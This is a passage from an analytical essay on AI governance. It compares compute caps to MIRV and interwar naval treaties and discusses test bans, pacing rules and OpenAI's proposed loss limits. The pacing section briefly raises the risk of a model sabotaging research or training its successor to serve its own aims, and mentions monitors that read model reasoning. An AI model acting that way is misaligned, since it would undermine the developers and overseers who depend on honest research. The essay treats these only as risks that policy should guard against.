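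By 2026 attention had shifted to who was using the chips and where. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad. The Bureau's 2023 rule had noted reports of Chinese companies using foreign data centres. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access.

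US policy on chip sales to China had meanwhile loosened. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the Bureau pressed staff to speed up approval of sales of the H200, a newer chip than the H100. Nvidia still stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

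### A bad unit or a rising yield

The 2022 rule restricted the H100 but not the H800, a chip of the same generation that was nearly as useful for training. The rule's measure was wrong from the start, and the government could correct it by choosing a better one.

A FLOP in 2026 is the same operation as a FLOP in 2022, but algorithmic progress lets developers do more with it. Redefining the FLOP would not make a count of training compute register this gain.

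Training compute never included inference. This mattered little while models gained almost nothing from thinking longer, but the omission became serious once reasoning models appeared, making training compute a worse measure than it had been.

The number of launchers was a good measure of the number of separately aimed warheads until MIRVs put several warheads on one missile. American MIRVs were already on alert when the two governments signed the Interim Agreement, so the negotiators chose to count launchers knowing that the number of warheads per launcher was rising.

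## The argument from MIRV to compute caps, premise by premise

The comparison with MIRV gives good reason to doubt that a fixed compute cap could keep AI below a given level of capability for long. It gives much less reason to think that a cap would achieve nothing. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. A limit on the number of units leaves the yield of each unit free to rise.
2. Parties that still want a larger total will raise the yield.
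3. The yield can rise fast enough to defeat the purpose of the limit.
4. Training compute resembles missile launchers in these respects.

If all four are true, developers will outrun any compute cap that governments adopt on its own.

Costlow (2022) similarly writes in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that arms control agreements typically shift competition into areas they leave uncontrolled rather than ending it. His main evidence comes from warships, so the argument can be tested on a case other than MIRV.

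### What a limit leaves free

A limit on the number of units almost by definition leaves the yield per unit free, since a rule that counts launchers does not count warheads. But negotiators can limit several things at once. SALT I also loosely restricted the size of silos, and the MIRI draft treaty combines its FLOP limits with a ban on research into better training methods. The argument therefore applies only to compute caps that are not combined with other limits.

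A compute cap may also hold down the yield by itself, which the launcher freeze did not do. Engineers could develop MIRVs without extra silos, but AI researchers need compute both to find better methods and to use them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), whose small-scale experiments Josephson described, lists the transformer and mixture of experts among the methods that pay off mainly in large training runs. It also lists methods that help about equally at every scale, such as FlashAttention, which does the same mathematics while moving less data in and out of a chip's memory.

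A cap does not block methods like FlashAttention, so the team concludes that hardware limits could slow progress but not stop it. A cap blocks a method that needs large runs only if the cap is set below the size of those runs. For example, Sanderson and colleagues report that mixture of experts helps most in runs above roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Even the MIRI draft would allow approved runs ten times that size.

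### Warships built up to the limit

The naval treaties between the world wars are a good test of whether parties respond to a limit by raising the yield. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which mainly covered capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the strategic weapons of the time. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets an eventual total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Other warships, apart from aircraft carriers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number.

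Navies responded by building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The U.S. Naval Institute article *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) calls this "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although the First World War had shown European navies no need for it. These cruisers were slower than many of the light cruisers they were supposed to hunt and were unlikely to survive a fleet battle. According to the article, navies wanted them because they were the most powerful ships allowed in their class and because rival navies had them. Costlow cites the historian Sadao Asada, who found that Japan led the world in heavy cruisers during these years and intended them as substitutes for battleships.

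The treaty may be less to blame than the 1931 article claims. American planners had spent two years before the conference designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Britain had just built a class only slightly smaller. Two of the navies had therefore chosen roughly this ship before the treaty made it the limit. The limit's effect is hard to separate from that of existing plans, and the same is true of the launcher freeze and MIRV. Japan's use of cruisers in place of battleships is better evidence for the premise, because the treaty had fixed Japan's battleship tonnage at 60 per cent of the American figure.

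The cruisers are also an imperfect parallel to MIRV, because navies moved their effort to ships outside the battleship total rather than getting more out of each ton of battleship. An AI developer under a training cap might similarly spend more on inference.

Germany's *Deutschland* class is a closer parallel. The Treaty of Versailles let Germany replace its old battleships only with ships of up to 10,000 tons, but did not fix the size of their guns. The Allies expected slow vessels for coastal defence, but German designers saved weight by using diesel engines and by welding the hull, which made it about 15 per cent lighter than riveting would have. They used the saved weight for armour and six 11-inch guns. An editorial note in the Office of the Historian's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)* describes the result as a ship within the tonnage limit whose striking power was comparable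 to a battleship's.

However, the ships were heavier than Germany declared. The *Deutschland* displaced about 10,600 tons, and the third ship of the class, the *Admiral Graf Spee*, displaced 12,340 tons, 23 per cent over the limit. Some of the apparent gain in yield therefore came from cheating. A compute cap could fail through efficiency gains and cheating at once, and an outside observer might find it hard to tell a very efficient developer from one that had used more compute than it reported.

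The main counterexample is the United States, whose navy did not build all the ships that the treaties allowed. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) notes that as late as 1936, American plans would not have brought the fleet up to its permitted strength until 1942. Costlow explains that Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that a later treaty might scrap. So parties raise the yield if they still want what the treaty limits, and some don't. A government that signed a compute cap because it feared advanced AI might well behave as Congress did, but the companies in its territory would still want better models.

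### A single gain and a repeated one

MIRV raised the average American launcher from one separately aimed warhead to about 4.25, and then the growth largely stopped, because a missile can lift only so much. Soviet ICBMs had a combined throw-weight of 9.95 million pounds in 1982. Schlesinger's higher projection of 12,000 warheads would have left about 830 pounds for each, including its share of the bus. 100,000 warheads would have left about 100 pounds for each, too little for any warhead of the period.

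Algorithmic efficiency has no known equivalent of throw-weight. A given capability presumably requires some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows what it is or how close developers are to it. In the meantime, efficiency gains compound, and the table compares them with MIRV over five years, the term of the Interim Agreement, and over eight years, the time the naval powers took to limit the number of heavy cruisers.

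| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to match MIRV's 4.25-fold gain | Total gain after five years | Total gain after eight years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.6× | 3.1 years | 10× | 43× |
| 3× | 1.3 years | 243× | 6,561× |
| 6× | 10 months | 7,776× | 1.7 million× |

These factors exaggerate the contrast, because capability does not rise in proportion to compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points. A 4.25-fold gain in efficiency adds

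0.168 × ln(4.25) ≈ 0.24 points,

and the best models were improving by 0.55 points a year. If AI efficiency made a single jump as large as MIRV's and then stopped, a compute cap would lose only about five months' worth of frontier progress. The gain in efficiency threatens a cap mainly because it keeps recurring.

Whether this defeats the purpose of a limit depends on what that purpose is. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes the naval treaty as an attempt to leave each country enough force for defence while making victory so uncertain that nobody would risk a war. A treaty with that aim can tolerate some growth in the total, provided it doesn't favour the attacker. MIRV favoured the attacker, so the extra warheads harmed SALT I more than their number alone would suggest.

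Governments could cap compute either to keep developers from ever reaching some dangerous capability or to slow progress. Steady gains in efficiency will defeat the first aim once the capability needs no more compute than the cap allows. If the aim is to slow progress, those gains reduce the cap's benefit but don't eliminate it.

### How far compute resembles launchers

Launchers and AI chips are both expensive and slow to build, and governments would count them because they can't directly count what worries them. The resemblance is weaker in how much each launcher or chip yields.

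MIRV was a distinct device, and the United States flight-tested it for two years before the first American missile carrying it went on alert. Algorithmic efficiency comes from many changes, most of them small. Some appear in published papers and companies keep others private, and a developer can adopt them without any visible test.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, take this as a reason to reject the whole approach. They call it a mistake to apply the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to AI, which they regard as a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory." (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article from one author's conversation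 with it.) They also assert that computing time, electricity, talent and a model's trained parameters can't be inspected or limited.

That is right about the yield but too sweeping about the units. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require operators to keep logs that are hard to falsify. He sees the difficulty in the secrets inspectors would learn while checking those logs.

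A chip inspector would have to establish both how many chips there are and what they are doing. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticises people who work on AI verification for often confusing two kinds of nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms control treaties check whether rivals have kept to an agreed limit on weapons. SALT I needed only the second kind, because a silo has only one use. Chips do ordinary commercial work most of the time, so a cap on compute would need both.

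A larger difference is that software can be copied. The United States had to fit MIRVs to 550 silos and 31 submarines one at a time, and paid for every warhead. A better training method works on every chip as soon as a developer installs the software. The trained model is just as easy to copy. Barnett puts the parameters of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. He estimates that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few of them.

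For this reason, a small failure is more serious under a compute cap than it was under SALT I. Hiding one extra silo would have gained the Soviet Union the warheads on one missile, but if a developer trains one model that a cap should have prevented, anyone who obtains the parameters can run as many copies as their chips allow. Governments also couldn't easily undo the failure. Crews can take warheads off a missile and let inspectors check, but Barnett notes that there is no reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. He also rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since researchers can't unlearn a method.

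The motives differ too. The people who ordered MIRVs wanted to threaten more targets, whereas AI companies improve efficiency to cut costs and would do so even if no government wanted more powerful AI. The United States and the Soviet Union decided to put more warheads on each launcher, and they could have decided not to. Under a compute cap, the capability obtained from a given amount of compute would rise even if every government obeyed the cap in good faith, unless governments also restrained the AI industry.

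Governments may also be more tempted to get around a limit on AI than one on nuclear weapons. Daley observes that some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, regardless of exactly how many weapons each had. A lead in AI might instead become a lasting monopoly, and a country that expected to gain that monopoly would have little reason to accept even monitoring.

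Training compute is therefore quite unlike launchers, but most of the differences make a cap on it easier to offset. The main exception is that a compute cap can slow growth in the capability gained per unit of compute. Someone who rejects the MIRV comparison because AI is different still has to explain why a compute cap would work better than the launcher freeze.

### Why a leaky cap can still help

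The best reply on behalf of caps starts from the same multiplication as the argument against them. If the total is units times yield, then halving the units halves the total, whatever happens to the yield. Suppose that without a cap developers would use 4.5 times as much compute each year, in line with the historical trend, and that efficiency improves sixfold each year. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, then grows by a factor of 4.5 × 6 = 27 a year. A cap at the current frontier would reduce this to 6. After three years the two cases differ by a factor of

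27<sup>3</sup> / 6<sup>3</sup> = 4.5<sup>3</sup> ≈ 91.

The rate of algorithmic progress cancels out, so the factor would still be 91 if efficiency improved 60-fold a year.

Based on Ho and colleagues' figures, such a freeze would cut the pace of progress by a little under half. After three years under the cap, the best models would be where they would otherwise have been after 1.6 years, a delay of about 1.4 years. This assumes that the cap would neither slow nor encourage algorithmic research.

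The weak spot is encouragement, because a cap would give developers more reason to work on efficiency. Simply multiplying units by yield assumes that limiting one does not raise the other. But efficiency would have to grow far faster to cancel the cap's effect, by 27-fold a year instead of sixfold in the example.

The naval treaties give a rough measure of how much of the capacity lost to a limit the parties can regain elsewhere. Arms Control Wonk reports that in 1922 the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, or about 1.78 million tons in all. When the three countries finally limited their heavy cruisers in 1930, the United States was allowed 180,000 tons, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. The total was about 435,000 tons, or about a quarter of what they had given up.

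Tonnage is a crude measure of fighting power, and the comparison leaves out submarines and destroyers but includes cruisers that the navies would have built anyway. Even so, the ten-year halt in battleship construction did keep the navies from building new capital ships, apart from a few that the treaty expressly allowed, as the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) notes. It is therefore hard to agree with Arms Control Wonk that the halt was "a fiction."

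A more serious objection is that the navies might not have built the missing battleships even without a treaty. Costlow argues that arms control usually confirms cuts that governments have already decided to make. Britain was planning its budgets on the assumption of no major war for ten years, and the Japanese navy minister privately admitted that there was "no chance" of completing his battleship programme. Similarly, the Soviet Union might not have built more silos after 1972 even without SALT I. The objection is weaker for AI as long as companies are spending heavily on larger training runs, because a cap would then stop runs that would otherwise go ahead.

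Defenders of caps also point out that a delay can be useful even if the limit eventually fails, but its value depends on who uses it. Costlow blames the naval treaties for encouraging Britain and the United States to rearm too slowly, which gave Japan an incentive to attack in 1941 before they caught up. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation at the 1930 conference, blamed Congress, the president and public opinion instead. On either account, Japan exploited a delay that its rivals wasted. Under a compute cap, governments could use the time to study the dangers of AI or develop ways of monitoring chips, but they would gain little if they just waited for the cap to expire.

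Finally, later agreements can build on a first one. The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on NavWeaps, limited heavy cruisers and held most submarines to 2,000 tons each. SALT II continued to count launchers, as the 1972 agreement had, and added lower ceilings for launchers of missiles with MIRVs. START later limited warheads as well. A compute cap would similarly produce registers of chips, trained inspectors and agreed definitions that later agreements could use. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same equipment and institutions whether they want to slow AI, steer it or stop it.

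But the corrections came slowly. The naval powers took eight years to close the cruiser gap, with one failed attempt at a conference in Geneva in 1927. SALT II came seven years after SALT I and never entered into force. Parties can also leave. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end its naval commitments. According to the Office of the Historian, the United States, Britain and France raised the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons in 1938 because they believed that Japan was building larger ones. If efficiency triples each year, a compute cap left uncorrected for eight years would end up allowing capabilities that took 6,561 times as much compute when the cap was set.

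### The version that survives

These objections still leave a narrower conclusion. If a compute cap stays at one level and nothing limits how much capability developers can get from each unit of compute, the cap will eventually allow any capability that better methods can bring within its limit. This defeats the purpose of a cap that governments intend as a permanent barrier, particularly since one forbidden model could be copied thousands of times. It also makes a cap less effective at slowing development, but a cap intended for that purpose may still be worth having as long as the delay justifies the effort of enforcement.

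The argument counts less against compute triggers than against caps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter to select models for further scrutiny. Such a filter is still useful for the models it catches, even if it misses some others.

The obvious way to strengthen a cap is to also limit how much each capped unit can deliver, but the history of MIRV suggests that this may be difficult for political reasons as much as technical ones. The United States left MIRVs out of SALT I because it was ahead in them. A country that led in algorithms but was short of chips would have a similar reason to welcome a compute cap and refuse any limit on research.

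## Restrictions at the testing stage

A ban on flight tests might have stopped MIRV, because nobody would have relied on the system before it had flown, and other countries could watch the flights. No stage of AI development is both early enough and visible enough for a similar ban. Experiments with new training methods come early enough, but researchers can run many of them undetected on a few chips. Large training runs are easier to detect, but by then the developer already has the better methods.

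### Why a flight-test ban might have worked

A MIRVed missile has to release each warhead at exactly the right speed and angle. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but only a flight shows whether they work together after a launch. Military leaders valued flight tests even for missiles already in service. In *Proposal for a Moratorium on Certain Strategic Weapons Systems*, Wheeler (1969), who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected to a test ban partly because it would have halted routine firings of the Polaris A-3, which carried three clustered warheads. He expected the military to lose confidence in that missile as a result. Commanders with this concern about a deployed missile would have been very unlikely to base a war plan on one that had never flown.

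Kieninger also writes that American officials expected satellites or radar to reveal MIRV tests, whereas a ban on deployment would have needed inspectors to count the warheads on each missile. Mondale and Muskie (1969), in *Importance of Arms Limitation Negotiations*, made the same argument to the Senate. A ban that both countries could verify without inspectors therefore had to take effect before testing ended.

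There was little time to ban MIRV tests, because American engineers finished testing in the summer of 1970. After that, a test ban could no longer keep MIRVs out of the American force. A ban agreed in 1969 would also have covered the Soviet programme, four years before its first flight.

In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium on MIRV tests. About forty senators came to support the idea, but Kissinger advised that it would limit the president's options. In July Gerard Smith suggested suspending tests of all multiple warheads if the Soviet Union started no new launchers. Senator Edmund Muskie wanted the United States to stop testing on its own for six months and resume if the Soviet Union tested. In April 1970 the United States offered a test ban on the condition of on-site inspection. The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban production and deployment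 without inspectors. Kissinger's staff called this proposal "essentially unverifiable" in their *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972).

Wheeler doubted that even a test ban could be verified. He accepted that the United States could detect full-range Soviet tests run in the usual way, but was less sure about other methods of testing. This objection is not very strong, because unusual or partial tests would probably have given Soviet commanders less confidence in the weapon. Wheeler also recalled that the Soviet Union had ended an earlier moratorium on nuclear tests without warning in 1961 and then carried out 113 tests within a year. This objection is stronger, since a government can prepare during a moratorium and then test quickly. A test ban also favours whichever side has tested more, which gives the other side a reason to refuse it, and Wheeler expected the Soviet Union to distrust an American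 offer if it believed that the United States had already proved the technology.

### Test rules in the ABM Treaty and SALT II

The United States and the Soviet Union did restrict tests in other agreements. Either country might have evaded the 1972 limits on missile defences by quietly improving ordinary air-defence missiles until they could intercept ballistic missiles. In Article VI of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each therefore promised not to give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars this ability and "not to test them in an ABM mode". Article II also defined an ABM interceptor to include any missile "of a type tested in an ABM mode". If a country tested an air-defence missile against a ballistic one, it would break the treaty and bring every missile of that type within the definition.

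The treaty text does not define such a test. The American delegation gave examples in April 1972, which are recorded in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). A missile would qualify if it flew against a target that followed the path of a strategic ballistic missile, or if it climbed higher than air defence would require. A radar would qualify if it measured such a target during reentry. Other countries could hope to observe all of this from a distance. The list covered only tests after the signing, and the Soviet delegation did not formally agree to it.

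New technology later made the rule harder to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the treaty drew no precise line between the defences it limited and theatre missile defences, which protect against shorter-range missiles. The United States had to negotiate one in the 1990s. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme for a much larger missile defence, also led to a dispute over testing. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the treaty was "at best ambiguous" about tests of technologies invented after 1972, while supporters of a stricter reading held that the ban on testing space-based and airborne systems covered them too.

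SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), counted a missile type as MIRVed if it had ever been flight-tested with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if it had also flown with one. If one launcher had contained or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of MIRVed missiles, except those used for tests and training. The treaty also counted every ICBM launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, this way. Neither side had to check how many warheads a particular missile carried to apply these rules, but a missile with a single warhead could count as MIRVed.

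SALT II never entered into force, but START did, and it took the idea further. According to the State Department's *START Treaty*, each missile of a new type counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles that type had carried in a flight test. A country could still load more reentry vehicles than it had tested, but it would then be relying on an untested arrangement.

### Where AI development could be stopped

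MIRV flight tests were suitable for a ban because they were necessary, visible from abroad, and early enough that banning them could prevent deployment. The table compares them with four points at which a rule could apply to AI.

| Stage | Can the developer do without it? | Who can observe it? | Does it come before the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight test of a MIRV | No | Other countries, from a distance | Yes, by one to two years |
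| Experiment with a new training method | Rarely | Often only the researchers | Yes |
| Start of a large training run | Not for a new frontier model | Other countries, if the cluster is large enough | Yes, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do |
| Capability test of a partly trained model | Yes | People with access to the developer's systems | Sometimes |
| Use of a new model in the company's own research | Yes, but its research may be slower | People with access to the developer's systems | After training, but before the model helps build its successor |

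### Experiments with better training methods

A ban on experiments would directly target how much capability developers get from each unit of compute. The MIRI draft treaty restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into training spread over unmonitored sites. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. The treaty's technical body would divide restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prevent. Governments also could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work.

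Scher and colleagues want these restrictions because they fear sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Governments would see from steady progress that the cap needed lowering, but a jump could come with little warning.

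Researchers usually have to try out a new method before they can rely on it, but the trial may be tiny. At the speed that the MIRI draft assumes, 16 H100s could complete the original transformer experiments, at 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, in

4 × 10<sup>19</sup> / 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> = 2,500 seconds,

or about 42 minutes. The draft would not require the owner to declare those chips or report the run. Arms control has met this problem before. The governments that banned nuclear tests in 1963 left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect, and both superpowers went on testing underground.

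Since inspectors couldn't see most experiments, the MIRI draft would have them monitor the researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and track their employment. Auditors would work inside high-risk organisations. Anyone who reported a violation could claim asylum. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

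Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. Governments could probably track that many people. But the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of the field. Interviews could not cover everyone able to run a 42-minute experiment, so the scheme would work best against large, organised research efforts.

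Restrictions on research can be criticized as intrusive, and Scher and colleagues agree that they are normally a bad idea. But they argue that without restrictions, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which they consider worse. They also point to precedents. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference accepted voluntary limits on their experiments with recombinant DNA. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private citizen produces it. The courts have never settled whether this rule is constitutional, which weakens the nuclear precedent. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

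Barnett sees ways around the interviews. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments might not let foreign inspectors near their classified programmes. Even if there were no secret AI programme, other countries would then have no proof of that, which would be a problem. He does think the small number of top researchers helps, since a government might struggle to recruit them without anyone noticing.

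AI that can do research is a more serious problem, because inspectors would have no human researcher to interview. Barnett accepts that restrictions on people would then be far less effective. Scher and colleagues reply that governments should act before such models exist, since they would otherwise have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. That reply is already partly out of date. When they wrote, existing models did not obviously speed up AI research, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this had changed by late 2026.

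A ban on research could be useful even if some researchers evaded it, because slowing the yearly gains in efficiency at all would keep a compute cap effective for longer. The bigger worry is that the ban would mainly restrict researchers who publish their work or can be interviewed, while secret state programmes continued. A country that suspected its rival of running such a programme would have a strong reason to cheat as well.

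### Approval before a large run

Governments could control the training runs that use new methods more easily than the small experiments that test them. A company can test an idea on a few chips, but it needs a large run to pretrain a new frontier model. Under the MIRI draft, the inspectors who approve runs could refuse one or demand changes. They could not take away data or storage devices, a limit meant to protect the company's secrets.

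The inspectors would also check the code against a list of approved techniques. A company that secretly found a better method could not use it in a large declared run, and if it tried, the code would be evidence of forbidden research. The list would therefore limit how much capability developers get from each FLOP, which a cap alone cannot do. SALT I would have had a similar rule if it had specified which kinds of missile each country could put in its silos.

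The approval rule leaves a gap because runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need no permission. If efficiency triples each year despite the research ban, then in ln(100)/ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years a run of that size will match what 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP can do today. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, this will take 2.6 years. Developers with forbidden methods would also have the most reason to use them below the threshold, because nobody checks the code there.

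Inspectors would also have to make sure that data centres meant to run old models were not training new ones. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow cables, which would hinder pretraining much more than inference but would work less well against reinforcement learning.

Developers get approval before training a model, so there is no dangerous model yet that could escape. Inspectors can enforce limits on FLOP and training methods, much as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons without assessing each weapon. But they know only how the developer will train the model, so they can't tell whether a run that meets the limits will produce a dangerous one.

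### Checks during the run

Training a large model takes weeks or months, during which developers regularly save copies of its parameters, called checkpoints. Inspectors can use these to examine a model before it is finished. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could ask for any checkpoint of a monitored run. If it ordered a pause, the order could cover every run of the same kind. START offers a partial precedent, because it required each country to share almost all the sensor data that its missiles transmitted during test flights.

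An engineer has to fly a missile to find out whether it works, but a developer can finish a model without testing it for dangerous abilities. A rule would have to require those tests. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

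Someone must also observe what happens inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself and embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that rules on frontier development can be independently audited. Evaluators could observe tests that satellites cannot detect, but only where a government or company lets them in. Using evaluators between rival countries would require on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union rejected in SALT.

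A check during training can also come too early or too late. A checkpoint from pretraining may seem harmless because the model only becomes good at long tasks after reinforcement learning. If a checkpoint is already dangerous, a pause prevents further training, but the model still exists and nobody could verify its deletion. The most useful checks would therefore look for abilities that appear well before the dangerous ones.

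A rule modelled on SALT II could make these tests more useful. If any version of a model showed a dangerous ability in any test, every copy and modified version would count as having it. The developer could not avoid the restriction by pointing to another test in which the model did not show the ability. START counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads it had flown with. That method would be less reliable for AI, because users can make a model more capable after its tests with better tools or a little extra training, whereas a country would hesitate to load many more warheads than it had tested.

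### Review before a company uses its own model

A company can use a new model for its own research before releasing it, so a review before public release may come too late to stop the model from speeding up AI development. According to the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the biggest question in the debate over "pacing", or deliberately slowing, AI is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

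In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose letting American companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least some months earlier. Their best guess for the delay is nine months. They hope the rule would lengthen the period in which AI improves itself, and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve the model's own aims.

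Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months. Without the rule, each model could help build the next one straight away. The rule would keep the newest model allowed to do research three generations behind the company's best, giving people nine months to look for faults in each model before it could influence the design of its successors.

The rule also becomes stricter as progress speeds up. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year, so a nine-month-old model would be about 0.4 points behind the frontier. If progress were twice as fast, the gap would be about 0.8 points. Regulators would need to know only when a model's training ended, not how capable it is.

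That date may be hard to establish, because developers keep training models after the main run to correct mistakes or improve them at particular tasks. If every update restarts the nine months, a company would lose the use of its research model whenever it fixed a fault. If updates don't count, the company could keep improving an old model indefinitely. It could also give the old model better tools or run it for longer on each problem. The rule restricts which models companies may use but, like the launcher freeze, doesn't limit how much they get out of each one.

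Enforcement would depend on auditors with access to the company's systems. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors would need to recognise when someone is using AI to automate AI research. A model that designs and runs training experiments would be a clear case, but a model that makes a program run faster might be helping either a customer or the next training run. A government can put auditors in its own companies, but it could not monitor this kind of use in another country's companies from abroad.

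One objection is that a rule on American companies would let China catch up. Lifland and colleagues answer that it would slow Chinese developers too, since they would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods and models to steal. This is plausible for companies that follow closely behind, but much less plausible for a developer that finds better methods on its own. Lifland and colleagues would prefer to extend domestic limits into an international agreement as early as possible.

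The rule also acts later than the MIRI draft would. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build catastrophically dangerous AI, and argues that governments should stop developers from training such a model at all. Under the age rule, a company can still train the model, and a thief could steal it during the nine months. After that, the company may use it for research, however capable it is.

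## Limits on measured capability

A capability limit restricts what an AI system can do, as measured by tests, regardless of the resources used to build it. Developers can make up for a compute cap by getting more capability from each FLOP. Under a capability limit, a developer who gets twice as much from each FLOP reaches the limit sooner but still has to stop there. START did something similar for missiles when it limited warheads as well as launchers.

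There is no agreed unit of capability that inspectors could count the way they count warheads. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about one candidate, pretraining loss. A limit on loss would probably slow AI development, but developers could still get more capability out of a model with the same loss. Measures closer to what governments fear leave less room for such gains, but they are harder to apply because testers need the model itself and can't be sure they have seen everything it can do.

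### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

Pachocki made the proposal on 22 November 2026, in the article that disclosed OpenAI's loss figures. He regards most methods in modern AI as ways to use the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of text. If new abilities come mainly from better prediction, it is natural to limit how well a model can predict.

To calculate the loss, an evaluator runs the model on a text it has not seen before and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

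**loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N**.

This average is also called log-perplexity. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, has a loss of 0.904 on the company's test code. Assuming natural logarithms, that is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of about 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.70 is equivalent to about 50 per cent.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of an advance that would be enough to allow crossing them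 is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI was already close to that window. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. Cotra and Denain measured a decline of 0.156 a year for 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

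A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a compute cap because a better pretraining method lowers the loss even without extra compute. The gains in algorithmic efficiency that weaken a FLOP threshold would therefore count against the limit, at least those from pretraining. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. Loss also keeps falling after models can answer nearly every benchmark question correctly, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called OpenAI's article on perplexity the most important thing the company had published in a while, and Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits.

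### Equal loss, unequal capability

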